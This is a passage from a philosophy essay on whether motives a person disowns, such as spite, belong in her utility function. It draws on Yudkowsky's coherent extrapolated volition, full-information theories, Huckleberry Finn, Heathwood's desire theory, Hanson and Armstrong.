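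Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a procedure for deciding what a superintelligent AI should do on behalf of humankind. It starts from each person's volition, which is roughly what they would decide under better conditions. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. Arbital lists three ways Yudkowsky would extrapolate a person's decisions: with more knowledge, with more arguments considered and assessed, and with more self-knowledge and somewhat more self-control. Someone who now wants revenge on the Capulet family might stop wanting it after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations.

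### Which part gets the self-control

Arbital lists self-control and adds in a parenthesis that one then has to ask which parts of a person ought to control the others. This problem is bigger than the parenthesis suggests, because self-control consists in one motive holding back another. An observer who gives the writer more self-control has to decide which of her motives should hold back the other. The observer can give her more information without taking a side between them, for instance by telling her who wrote the review.

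In the writer's case, it seems obvious that ambition should override distraction and spite. But suppose she had coolly planned the attack, and each night she failed to post it because she pictured her rival reading it and felt pity. With more self-control, she would post it. We can't say whether that would improve her without first deciding whether the grudge or the pity should determine what she does, and that is very close to deciding which of them belongs in her utility function.

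One could give control to whichever parts of the writer she would want to have it. Yudkowsky proposes something similar for desires in general: a person's volition should take into account only the desires that the person would want it to. In his example, the AI settles whether Fred wants a desire included before it uses his volition to answer anything else. This rule is sensible for someone who already believes that endorsement decides what counts, but the original question was whether rejected wants belong in the function, and the rule excludes them from the start. Someone who thinks every motive counts could design a rival procedure that informs all of the writer's motives equally well and gives none of them control over the others, which might leave her spite intact. Both procedures idealise her, so deciding to idealise does not settle which one to use.

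Yudkowsky treats a harder case similarly. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation for his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky extrapolates that if Fred's hatred diminished, he would be horrified by his earlier decision, and concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

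Telling Fred about his hatred only corrects a mistake, but turning the hatred down favors one part of him over another. One could instead turn down his belief that hatred never justifies killing, and the resulting Fred might look back on his scruples with contempt. Yudkowsky turns down the hatred because Fred hopes to be rid of it, a hope Yudkowsky expects to grow stronger over the years. That is a good reason if a person's hopes about what kind of person to be outrank his hatreds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a subjectivist can just assume this. His reason is much like Watson's objection to Frankfurt, that a wish to be rid of a desire is only another desire. In 1994, Smith made a similar complaint about theories that follow Hume and appeal to second-order desires instead of stronger ones.

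Leaving out self-control does not remove the difficulty. The direction about arguments must exclude manipulative ones, and Arbital separates valid arguments from manipulation by conditions we would endorse. Smith's requirement of coherence is no more neutral. The writer's desires would fit together better if she lost her spite, but also if she stopped minding it. More knowledge is the most neutral improvement, but Carlsmith points out that it may not help with this kind of conflict. If Hume was right that facts cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake, even knowing all the facts would not determine it.

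So idealisation can correct the mistakes of someone who accepts endorsement as the standard, but it can't show that endorsement is the right standard.

### Spite that survives and a vow that does not

Suppose the rival did write the cruel review, and the writer knows it. She also knows how much the attack would hurt and how little it would help her. Her spite doesn't fade however often she goes over the facts, and she still rejects it.

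She also has a motive that she endorses. When she was nineteen and her brother was in hospital, she vowed that if he lived she would spend every Friday evening in prayer. He recovered. She believes the vow saved his life, and she is proud of keeping it. In fact, the hospital had confused his test results with another patient's, and he was never in danger. If she learned this and thought it through, she would give up the vow and wouldn't miss it.

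Suppose an evening of writing scores 0.6 on her ambition, an evening of prayer 0.9 on the vow, and the attack 1 on her spite, and all other scores are 0. Which option ranks highest this Friday depends on which test the utility function uses.

| Motives that count | Write | Pray | Post an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she endorses now (ambition, vow) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Those that would survive full information (ambition, spite) | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
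| Those she would endorse with full information (ambition) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Brandt's test favours the attack. Railton's adviser would favour writing, assuming the informed writer still feels spite but does not want her actual self to want the rival hurt. Yudkowsky's procedure would give the same result. In the last row, information removes the vow but not the spite. Her disapproval removes the spite, and she disapproved of it before she knew any of these facts.

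She might go on praying even after she heard about the mix-up, if she keeps the vow out of gratitude or because she thinks a promise to God binds her whatever prompted it. Full information can also lead people to endorse a motive they had disowned. Watson's man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil might accept them if he stopped believing in the devil. Whoever writes the function has to know both the person and the facts. A believer and an atheist will expect full information to affect religious vows very differently.

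Yudkowsky measures how far such a prediction goes beyond the actual person. He calls the distance short if she would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion, and medium if she would need extended education and argument before it became obvious to her. If the writer would give up the vow as soon as she saw a letter from the hospital, the distance is short. If she would give it up only after years of reading, the distance is longer and the prediction relies more on reflection improving her judgement, which experiments give some reason to question.

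### Whether one adviser can compare lives

An adviser who helps with one Friday evening needs to know about a review and a hospital, but one who advises on whether to enter a convent must compare two whole lives, and critics doubt that any single adviser could do this. The philosopher Connie Rosati describes full-information theories as moving people from their limited perspectives to a "bird's-eye perspective" on all the lives they might lead. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she objects that the adviser may not care about what the actual person cares about, and that such an adviser may not be possible.

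Her example for the charge about caring is a person who freely tells her friends their faults. The adviser needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If the person herself has none, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to. The writer's spite raises the same difficulty. To fully grasp how the attack would feel to the rival, an adviser might need so much sympathy that she no longer felt any spite. It would then be hard to say whether she had lost the spite because she knew the facts or because she had become a kinder person.

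In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati's related worry that a person's ideals may conflict with her current motives. He treats those ideals as part of her motivational system, so an adviser who starts from her motives also starts from her ideals. This helps a blunt person who wishes she were kinder, but not one who is content as she is.

Brandt's definition of "good" calls for the facts to be presented vividly, but David Velleman argued in a 1988 paper that different ways of presenting the same facts can lead people to want different things. A short film of the rival in tears might remove the writer's spite, while an equally accurate film of the rival enjoying the cruel review might revive it. Showing her both would not settle the matter if their order or length made a difference. One could choose the presentation that gives her the best sense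 of what an option would be like for her, but the attack attracts her partly because of what it would be like for someone else.

Rosati's other objection concerns an adviser who has to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a particular sort of person. To appreciate both, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

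David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Sobel thinks people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another as a newcomer would. Someone who has kissed many people cannot find out what a kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. According to crazy88's outline of Sobel's argument, the most plausible remedy is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering convent life as an outsider may be very different from living it as a believer, and the process might drive the adviser mad. With her superior knowledge, she might also decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader objection that the limits these theories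 remove have a fundamental role "in shaping our capacity to value".

Some replies lower the standard the adviser has to meet. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the dispute, gwern attacks the premise that the adviser must never err, and argues that for any moral theory one can construct cases that would mislead its followers. The same summary describes a 2006 thesis in which Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa, in another 2006 thesis, argues that an adviser could assess a life from knowledge about it, without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't show an ideal adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only to *full* information. They don't rule out an adviser who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing.

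crazy88 and a co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a kind of parliament. Many simulated versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, would vote and trade with one another. No member would need amnesia, and members could negotiate when their advice conflicted. The pair admit that no member would have the experience to compare her own life with every other, that most of the members might be mad, and that the worry about being better off dead remains. They also defend the parliament only as a way for an AI to find out roughly what a person values, not as a definition of what she values. It seems reasonable as a practical method, but whoever sets it up has to decide which versions to include, and deciding whether to include a version of the writer who relishes her spite means answering the original question.

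These replies make the problem of comparing lives look less serious. An adviser who knows much more than the writer, though not everything, could still tell her about the hospital's mistake, and a theory does not fail just because it leaves some pairs of lives unranked.

### Why a subjectivist should idealise

Subjectivists about a person's good hold that her desires make things good for her, and do not merely indicate what is good. In his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch asks why anyone who believes this should replace her actual desires with idealised ones. He compares idealising to checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would need to check the battery.

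Subjectivists then seem to face a dilemma. Counting all actual desires gives plainly wrong answers about what is good for people. Idealised desires give better answers, but someone who adopts them for that reason seems to be judging them by a standard that does not come from desires. This is not a problem for philosophers who accept such a standard. Shemmer (2011) reports in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that James Griffin, for instance, holds that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. A subjectivist cannot say this without giving up subjectivism. Enoch allows, however, that a subjectivist who aims to revise our ordinary idea of value, instead of describing it, is in a better position.

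Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealising despite his earlier attack on full-information theories. His example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel thinks that in a sense she doesn't want this marriage, because she wants it only as she falsely imagines it. Information makes her desire respond to what the marriage would really be like. Similarly, professional tasters cleanse their palates between ice creams to get an accurate impression of each flavour, and they don't need to know in advance which flavour they ought to prefer.

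Sobel's argument answers Enoch where information is concerned. It explains why the writer's vow is excluded, since she wants to honour a bargain that she believes saved her brother's life, and there was no such bargain. But the argument supports giving her more knowledge, not more self-control. She already knows exactly what humiliating her rival would be like and still wants to do it, so the argument gives no reason to exclude her spite.

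Enoch says that subjectivists should by default count all of a person's actual desires, because only then can they be sure that what they call her good is not alien to her. Sobel replies that this would include desires from which she is alienated. On Enoch's default, hurting her rival would be part of the writer's good, even though she finds this more foreign than the advice of an informed version of herself.

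Enoch raises a similar challenge to theories that don't idealise. Robert Noggle gives priority to the desires a person identifies with more strongly, and Enoch asks why those should count and others should not. Sobel's point about alienation is an answer if the aim is to describe a good that the person can recognise as hers. It will not persuade someone who thinks that satisfying a grudge benefits the person who holds it, however foreign the grudge feels to her. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

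### When idealisations disagree

Even if there are good reasons to idealise a person's values, different ways of doing so can give different results. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idealising view but thinks this is a serious problem for it. He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, though the novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. On the idealising view, her values are egoistic if her idealised self has read it and altruistic if not. She might call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her something true. The order in which she read several books might also matter.

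The writer could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as divided about procedures as she is about her motives, and if her present choice is final, she can't be wrong about it. Carlsmith thinks people do revise such choices. Someone who finds that her favoured way of reflecting would make her give up something she cherishes may decide that the way of reflecting is at fault. Letting her idealised self choose instead is circular, because finding out what that self would choose already requires a procedure for idealising her. The procedure also needs more than the approval of the person who comes out of it, since a competent brainwasher could make the writer grateful for the brainwashing.

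The different procedures might still give the same result. Smith expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. Carlsmith is less confident, but he notes that partial agreement would still be useful. Hardly any plausible version of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so a person can safely regard that desire as a mistake. For the writer, most procedures that include the hospital's letter would remove the vow. Their results would vary much more for her spite, depending on whether the procedure consults her disapproval, reduces her anger or only informs her.

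Carlsmith does not think a person would have to accept what her idealised selves endorse, even if they all agreed. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and everything in him that led to it. Likewise, if every fully informed version of the writer came to relish her spite, she could still reject their advice.

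## Every motive counts

Some people think the writer's spite belongs in her utility function along with her ambition and her taste for videos, however much she disapproves of it. Their reasons differ. The spite might be better evidence of what she cares about than her principles are, or satisfying it might simply be good for her. She might get more of what she wants by accommodating it, or she might be wrong to think she can do without it. One of these arguments can fail without weakening the others, and not all of them support counting every motive.

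### Huckleberry Finn's better motive

Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) made an episode from chapter 16 of Mark Twain's novel famous among philosophers. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck becomes "all over trembly and feverish" with guilt. By the morality he grew up with, he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. Then two men hunting for runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is white. Huck says yes, and lets them believe that his father is on board with smallpox, so they keep away. Afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do his duty.

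In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call this inverse akrasia. Huck acts against his moral convictions, as an akratic person does, but he does the right thing and we admire him for it. Arpaly and Schroeder use such cases against theories that identify a person with a "Real Self", usually his reflective reason or his higher-order desires. On those theories, Huck's kindness is an outside force that overcame him, so he would deserve no more credit for saving Jim than if a current had carried the raft out of the men's reach.

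In their own theory, which takes the whole self into account, a person deserves more praise or blame for an act the better its motives are integrated with the rest of his personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and conflicts little with his other deep beliefs and desires. Huck would deserve less credit if he had lied to the men on a whim, but his concern for Jim has grown through their days together on the river and affects much else that he does.

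A utility function built from Huck's endorsements would give weight to Miss Watson's property and none to Jim's freedom, which seems to reverse his priorities. A defender of endorsement can reply that an idealised Huck, one who saw through the doctrines he grew up with, would surely approve of his kindness. But we can see that the actual Huck cares about Jim without working out what the idealised one would think. The order of improvements also matters, because if Huck had gained self-control before better beliefs, he would have handed Jim over.

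Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about praise and blame, so applying it to what a person values takes a further step. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes that step in order to criticise it. On this view, we praise someone like Huck because his unendorsed motive reveals more about what he truly cares about than his misguided judgement does. If so, a person can care about something without approving of caring about it. The paper lists Arpaly and Schroeder among the prominent defenders of this approach, but notes that they reject talk of a real self altogether.

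They seem right to reject it. If Huck had turned Jim in, he would have shown inverse enkrasia, which is doing wrong by sticking to a mistaken judgement against one's better feelings. If his kindness were his real self, the betrayal would have been foreign to him, yet he would have chosen it for reasons he accepted. It is more natural to say that both the kindness and the bad principles were his.

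Our own morals may be part of the reason we are confident about Huck. A post from Oxford University Press (2015) discusses a study by Newman, Knobe and Bloom in which people judged a man whose principles condemned his attraction to other men. People who saw nothing wrong with the attraction tended to think his feelings showed who he was deep down, while people who disapproved of it tended to think his principles did. Readers who hate slavery may see Huck's kindness as the real Huck for a similar reason. The post calls the result puzzling, partly because it appears in some comparisons of good and bad conduct but not in others.

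Twain's book may not fit the argument either. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading doesn't support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw, especially given the last part of the novel, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's long and pointless game of rescuing Jim, who stays locked up while the boys play it. This makes it harder to believe that Huck's concern for Jim is deep. It matters less to the philosophical point, since one can imagine a boy who behaves as Huck does in chapter 16 and never meets Tom again.

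So the case gives a good reason to deny that a motive counts only if its owner approves of it. It doesn't show that all motives count, or count equally, because that also depends on how well each motive is integrated with the person's others. If the writer's spite clashes with nearly everything else she cares about, it is poorly integrated and we learn little about her from it. But ugly motives can also be well integrated. A man who is cruel in his friendships, his jokes and his work is a cruel man, even if he sincerely deplores cruelty.

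### Attraction without approval

Satisfying the writer's spite might be good for her, whether or not it reveals much about her. Chris Heathwood defends the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Other defenders have restricted the theory to informed desires, second-order desires, autonomous desires and so on. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood is inclined to reject all these restrictions. He wants to count a person's actual desires, including first-order desires, desires about other people and desires that aren't autonomous.

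The one restriction Heathwood accepts is that only desires of genuine attraction affect well-being. A person has such a desire when something appeals to her, she has some enthusiasm for it, and she tends to look forward to it with pleasure. The word "desire" also has a behavioural sense, in which a person wants something if she is disposed to act so as to get it. In this sense, she wants to do anything she does voluntarily, and her strongest desire is for whatever she would choose first.

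He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk in the country after a morning's work. Then a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance, and Gosling reluctantly goes to see him. Since he was free to take the walk, he must in one sense have wanted the visit more, though in another sense he didn't want it at all. Similarly, a person planning a day out with a friend can sensibly say, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do." Derek Parfit used this remark to show that "want" is ambiguous, since otherwise the speaker would be contradicting herself.

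Someone can also be disposed to do something without finding it appealing. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear anything, and the idea of a radio being on doesn't appeal to him. Quinn could not see how this state gave him any reason to turn on radios, and Heathwood adds that doing so wouldn't benefit him.

The distinction can count against motives that a person endorses. Heathwood describes a smoker who quits and spends a month fighting nearly constant cravings. Throughout the month he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, so a theory based on behaviour implies that the month was a good one. He would call it dreadful, since he was drawn to cigarettes and found nothing appealing in not smoking. If he then died of an unrelated aneurysm, the month of self-denial would have brought him no benefit.

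Heathwood's theory implies that if the writer finds the chapter tedious one night and works on it purely out of principle, the work does little for her well-being that evening, though the finished book may delight her later. The videos do appeal to her, and so does the thought of her rival's embarrassment, if she relishes it. Satisfying her desire for that embarrassment would be good for her in itself.

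Endorsement matters in this theory but has no special authority. Heathwood says that feeling guilty about something involves a genuine desire not to have done it. If the writer is repelled by her own spite, her repulsion counts too, and posting the attack would frustrate it. Her disapproval therefore counts as one more desire, weighted by its strength, and cannot veto the others. Someone who sides with Frankfurt or Watson will object that this mistakes her verdict on her desires for another desire.

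Heathwood replies by drawing on Railton's idea that a person's good cannot leave her cold. He points out that this idea requires her to be attracted to her good, and that a desire she disowns can easily meet this requirement. For example, the writer is attracted to her rival's downfall even if she wishes it left her cold.

The reply is persuasive about well-being, but that is only one of the four purposes a utility function might serve. In another of Heathwood's cases, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full. You act against your own interest, but Heathwood doesn't suggest that you should have eaten the slice. One can agree with him that satisfying the writer's spite would benefit her and still agree with Watson that she places no value on satisfying it.

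### Hanson's case for a truce

Robin Hanson recommends compromise between the conscious and unconscious parts of the mind without first deciding which holds a person's real values. In his comment on *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, he argued that if the slave (the conscious part) compromised, the master (the unconscious part) would need to adjust it less often, and the slave could keep its illusion of being in control. He also described the gap between the two sets of values as a kind of hypocrisy that helps people win friends and allies, so inner peace might require being honest with others and losing some of that advantage.

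Dai then asked whether the conscious part would have an ethical obligation to respect the other part's preferences if it could win outright with the help of an AI. Hanson replied that neither part can function without the other, and that he found it hard to have reliable opinions about a complete redesign of the human mind. This leaves Dai's moral question unanswered, because Hanson had given the conscious part a reason to come to terms with a partner it cannot get rid of, and Dai was asking about its obligations if it could.

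Hanson argues generally in *Prefer Peace* that no side of a person is strong enough to win cleanly, so all-out war among them risks destroying everything, and every side can expect to get more of what it wants from a deal. Caplan (2009) called this wishful thinking, because some sides have an advantage in conflict and it takes only one side to start a fight. A reader named Rob replied to Caplan that fighting uses up resources, so if neither side overestimates its chances, some deal should give each what it expected from the fight plus a share of what the fight would have wasted.

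Rob's argument is easy to check with numbers. Suppose the writer has four free hours, and a struggle between ambition and distraction would waste one of them and leave three for the winner. If ambition wins two times in three, it gets two hours on average and distraction gets one. Splitting the evening into two and a half hours of writing and one and a half of videos gives both of them more. If ambition wins nine times in ten, the averages are 2.7 hours and 0.3, and a split of 3.2 and 0.8 is still better for both. The motive more likely to win can therefore get a larger share, but both still gain from splitting the time.

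Bargaining between motives can fail in other ways. If ambition expects to win nine times in ten and distraction expects to win seven times in ten, they will hold out for 2.7 and 2.1 hours, which add up to more than the four hours in the evening. Some prizes can't be divided, as Rob accepted. The writer, for example, must either post the attack or not. The parties must also be able to keep their promises, and a person who agrees with herself to watch for ninety minutes may watch for longer.

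The terms of such a truce depend on how much trouble each motive can cause. A person concedes a lot to a craving that can ruin a week, but very little to a wish to learn the piano that has never disrupted anything. So a truce is a sensible way to live with one's motives, but poor evidence of what they are worth.

Hanson gives another reason to count the lower motives. *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which finds high-minded explanations for actions the company took for profit. People who notice that their ideals explain little of what they do can try harder to live up to them or admit that they care about them less than they thought. Hanson favours admitting it. Yudkowsky accepted in the comments that his motives might be worse than they seemed to him, but not that this changed his ideals. He wrote, "It means that, having made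 my decision, I now need to enforce it." Hanson may be right about what drives people but wrong about how they should respond, because the writer could discover that spite moved her more than she knew and still have to decide whether to give it any weight.

### What one might leave out by mistake

Yudkowsky also supplied an argument that helps the other side. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he criticizes people who think they have found a simple goal that would be safe to give to a superintelligent AI. He says that humans have "a thousand shards of desire", most of which don't derive from any of the others. A mother, for example, doesn't love her daughter in order to promote some further good. He thinks that giving a superintelligence every human value except one could lead to a result worse than death. His example is Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines look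 after people in every way but leave them no control over their own lives.

People listing their values can easily leave out motives they disown, because they are ashamed of them or don't think of them as values. Watson's man who blames the devil for his sexual inclinations would omit sex. An earnest person might omit play because they have always seen it as time taken from work. Almost everyone would omit the desire for status, since few admit to it, and Dai's conscious slave would omit it honestly. Yet a world without flirting, games or showing off would lack a good deal of what people enjoy, including much of their art and conversation.

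This supports caution, but it does not show that every motive has value. Some omissions would be disastrous, but others might not be, and a powerful machine that gave weight to human cruelty could be disastrous too. Yudkowsky himself is willing to leave out a hatred, as the case of Fred and Steve shows. One of his readers went further and recommended trying to reduce one's morality to a few stated values, then looking at where the short version goes wrong. The reader often found that the original morality, rather than the short version, needed changing.

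How much caution makes sense depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the writer is 90% sure that her love of play is worthless. If she would lose 50 units by dropping it wrongly and 2 by keeping it needlessly, then dropping it has an expected loss of 5 and keeping it 1.8, so she should keep it. Now suppose she is equally sure that her spite is worthless, but would lose only 1 unit by dropping it wrongly and 20 by keeping it needlessly. Dropping it then has an expected loss of 0.1 and keeping it 18, so she should drop it. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same doubt can be a reason to keep one motive and not another.

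### Asking what a motive is for

Before she drops a motive, then, she might try to find out what it does for her. This is the main method of Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that the American family therapist Richard Schwartz began to develop in the 1980s. It treats the mind as a family of parts and holds that none of them is bad. Some parts, which Schwartz calls exiles, carry old pain or shame. Managers try to prevent anything from stirring up the pain, for example by making a person a perfectionist. Firefighters act when the pain breaks through anyway, and may drive her to drink, binge or lash out. The therapist helps the client ask a troublesome part, with curiosity, what it fears would happen if it stopped. The therapist hopes that once the client has attended to the pain, the part can give up its extreme role.

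Kaj Sotala reaches a similar picture without assuming little people in the head. He asks how an engineer might build a robot that must not repeat a disaster. The robot could record what came before the disaster, avoid anything similar, and have an emergency routine that overrides its other activities if the danger comes close. It would then have something like managers and firefighters. It would also overreact, as people do, to harmless situations that resembled the one before the disaster.

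Other writers recommend the same attitude outside therapy. In *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, Nate Soares suggests facilitating a negotiation between one's conflicting impulses, assuming that each has a good purpose even if it pursues that purpose badly. He would ask an uneasy part what it wants to say and what outcome would satisfy it. A therapist's essay, *You are not too “irrational” to know your preferences*, holds that people feel their wants and use reason only to decide what to do about them. On this view, reasons against acting on a want do not make it invalid.

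Suppose the writer asks what her spite is for, and concludes that it protects her from feeling as small as she did when she read the cruel review. That aim is easy to endorse, but counting it is different from counting the spite. Her utility function would then include not being humiliated again. The attack might serve that aim badly, since a public quarrel could humiliate her further, and a supportive email from her editor might serve it much better. Nothing in the function would make her rival's pain good in itself. The therapeutic view includes the purpose of every part of a person, but it often replaces what that part makes the person want.

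It also assumes that every motive has a protective purpose. This is a sensible assumption in therapy, because people who despise their own motives rarely learn much about them. But it is hard to test as a general claim, since a sympathetic listener can tell a protective story about almost any motive. Trials of the therapy could show that clients benefit from this approach, but not that every motive belongs in a utility function.

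### Compulsion and sadism

Compulsions are a problem for anyone who measures how much a motive matters by how strongly it moves a person. By that measure, someone who checks the stove five times a night, even when she loses sleep or misses trains because of it, cares about checking stoves more than almost anything. Heathwood avoids this result without appealing to endorsement. If the fifth check has no appeal for her and she is just driven to do it, she is like Quinn in his radio example, and the check itself does her no good, though any relief it brings is a separate matter.

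The same reasoning applies to a case in which Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Each morning the addict wakes with a very strong desire for another dose, and he always has one to hand. He satisfies a strong desire every day, yet it is hard to believe that this makes his life better. Heathwood agrees, provided that the addict only feels compelled to take the drug. If the drug genuinely appeals to him, Heathwood thinks he does benefit, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. This is easier to accept once one remembers that, unlike real addicts, he never needs a larger dose, falls ill or worries about his supply. Heathwood compares him to someone who has discovered a new food or hobby.

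Sadism is a harder case because a sadist looks forward to hurting people and enjoys it, so his desire passes Heathwood's test. It may also be deep and well integrated enough to pass Arpaly and Schroeder's. The usual reply is that a cruel desire counts but other things outweigh it. Heathwood's earlier paper *The problem of defective desires* (2005) defends a theory of well-being based on actual desires against the objection that some desires, including base ones, are bad for a person to satisfy. He argues that each supposedly defective desire either isn't defective or is defective in a way the theory can allow. For instance, satisfying it might frustrate many other desires. If the writer posts the attack, she may lose friends, sleep and her publisher's goodwill, which all count against posting it.

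The reply gives the right practical answer for the mother whose baby won't stop screaming. Even if drowning the child attracts her for a second, her other wants far outweigh that urge, because nearly all of them depend on her not doing it. But on Watson's account she does not value drowning the child even slightly, so there is nothing to outweigh.

The reply is easier to accept if one separates the sadist's welfare from the question of what anyone should do about it. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the social utility function, which adds up everyone's welfare. Heathwood says it isn't clear whether Harsanyi meant that satisfying these desires doesn't benefit the person who has them, or only that society should ignore the benefit. Someone who thinks every motive counts can take the second position and hold that successful revenge may benefit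 the avenger even if a judge gives that benefit no weight.

### When the motive is very strong

Saying that other motives outweigh a cruel one doesn't settle what happens if the cruel one is stronger. According to Heathwood's survey chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most or all desire theorists would agree that the stronger a desire is, the more beneficial it is to satisfy it. So a cruel desire could in principle be strong enough to outweigh the others.

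For example, if we count all three motives in the writer's original table and multiply the spite row by *s*, the strength of her spite, the attack scores 0.4 + *s*, scrolling scores 1.2 + 0.3*s* and writing scores 1.0. The attack comes first once *s* is above about 1.14, when her spite is only about 14% stronger than in the original table. If we also count her disapproval, as a wish not to be a spiteful person, it adds *d* to the scores for scrolling and writing but nothing to the score for the attack. The attack then comes first when *s* is greater than (0.8 + *d*) ÷ 0.7.

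| Strength of her wish not to be spiteful (*d*) | The attack ranks first if spite is stronger than (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 8.29 |

Stronger disapproval raises the threshold at which her spite would outweigh it, but never removes that threshold. A ceiling on how much any single motive can contribute would limit her love for her brother as well as her spite. A ceiling on spite alone needs a justification. If the justification is that she rejects her spite, then how much a motive counts depends on whether she endorses it, which is a different view.

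Heathwood could accept the result. Suppose the grudge has taken over the writer's life, and the book and her friends no longer attract her much. Ruining her rival might then be best for her, in the sense of giving her most of what appeals to her, though it would still be wrong. This conclusion is unpleasant but tenable, because what is good for a person need not be decent.

It is much less believable as an account of what she values. If she loathes the grudge even while it consumes her, then she has more to resist when it grows from twice to ten times its old strength. It would be odd to say that she now values her rival's ruin five times as much. A friend looking after her phone would not have five times as much reason to hand it over, either.

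## Every motive enters, and endorsement sets its weight

A middle position includes every motive in the utility function but lets endorsement affect how much each one counts. The writer's disapproval of her spite is then more than one extra desire but less than a veto, so the spite counts for less than its strength suggests. Anyone who takes this position has to say how much less, and the ranking of her options for the evening can depend on the answer.

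### Preferences over preferences

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher known for his work on decision theory, opened The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974), a double issue, with an essay on preferences among preferences. Jeffrey treats a preference as a relation between propositions. "The writer prefers scrolling to writing" is itself a proposition, so she can rank it against others. If *A* stands for writing and *B* for scrolling, her state on a bad night is:

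*B* pref *A*, and (*A* pref *B*) pref (*B* pref *A*)

She prefers scrolling but wishes she preferred writing. These two preferences are consistent because the first is between two evenings and the second is between two states of her own mind.

One objection to this model is that a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences she already has. She judges any change to them by her present preferences, and a change would lead her to make choices she now ranks lower. But she may care about her preferences for reasons other than the choices they lead to. She might be ashamed of her spite even if she were sure she would never act on it.

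The economic model in *Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference more narrowly, as preferring to behave as if one held it. By this definition, the writer could get what she wants by working all evening, even if she longed for her phone the whole time. That may be enough for her on a night with a deadline, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to stop longing.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed ranking whole orderings of options, not just single preferences. The writer's three options can be put in six strict orders. When her motives are given equal weight and added, scrolling comes first, the attack second and writing last. She might most like to have the order writing, scrolling, attack, followed by the order scrolling, writing, attack. She might rank the two orders that begin with the attack lowest. This ranking shows that she would rather be lazy than vindictive,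 which a simple list of endorsed and disowned motives does not show.

A person's ranking of possible preference rankings doesn't determine how much authority it has, and Sen did not settle this. The preference ranking she would most like to have might replace her actual one, or it might only add some support to the options it favours. A ranking of rankings also doesn't measure how much she prefers one to another, so it gives no weights for a utility function.

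The psychologist Keith Stanovich, quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, gives a reason against letting the higher preference win automatically. John smokes and wishes he preferred not to. If he compares the wish with the habit, he may find he cares more about the wish, and this may lead him to join a programme or avoid smoky bars. But he may instead find he prefers smoking to having the wish, in which case Stanovich suspects the wish would weaken over time.

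In both cases John moves toward what *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) calls rational integration, or consistency between first-order and second-order preferences, which he can reach by changing either one. Stanovich says philosophers tend to treat the highest level of preference as the true self. He prefers Otto Neurath's image of a boat that its crew must repair at sea. The crew stand on some planks to replace others, and they may be standing on a rotten one. Likewise, a person can pick up a harmful second-order preference from the people around her, as Huck did.

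### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a procedure for combining one person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function that an AI system could use. He explained his reasoning in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

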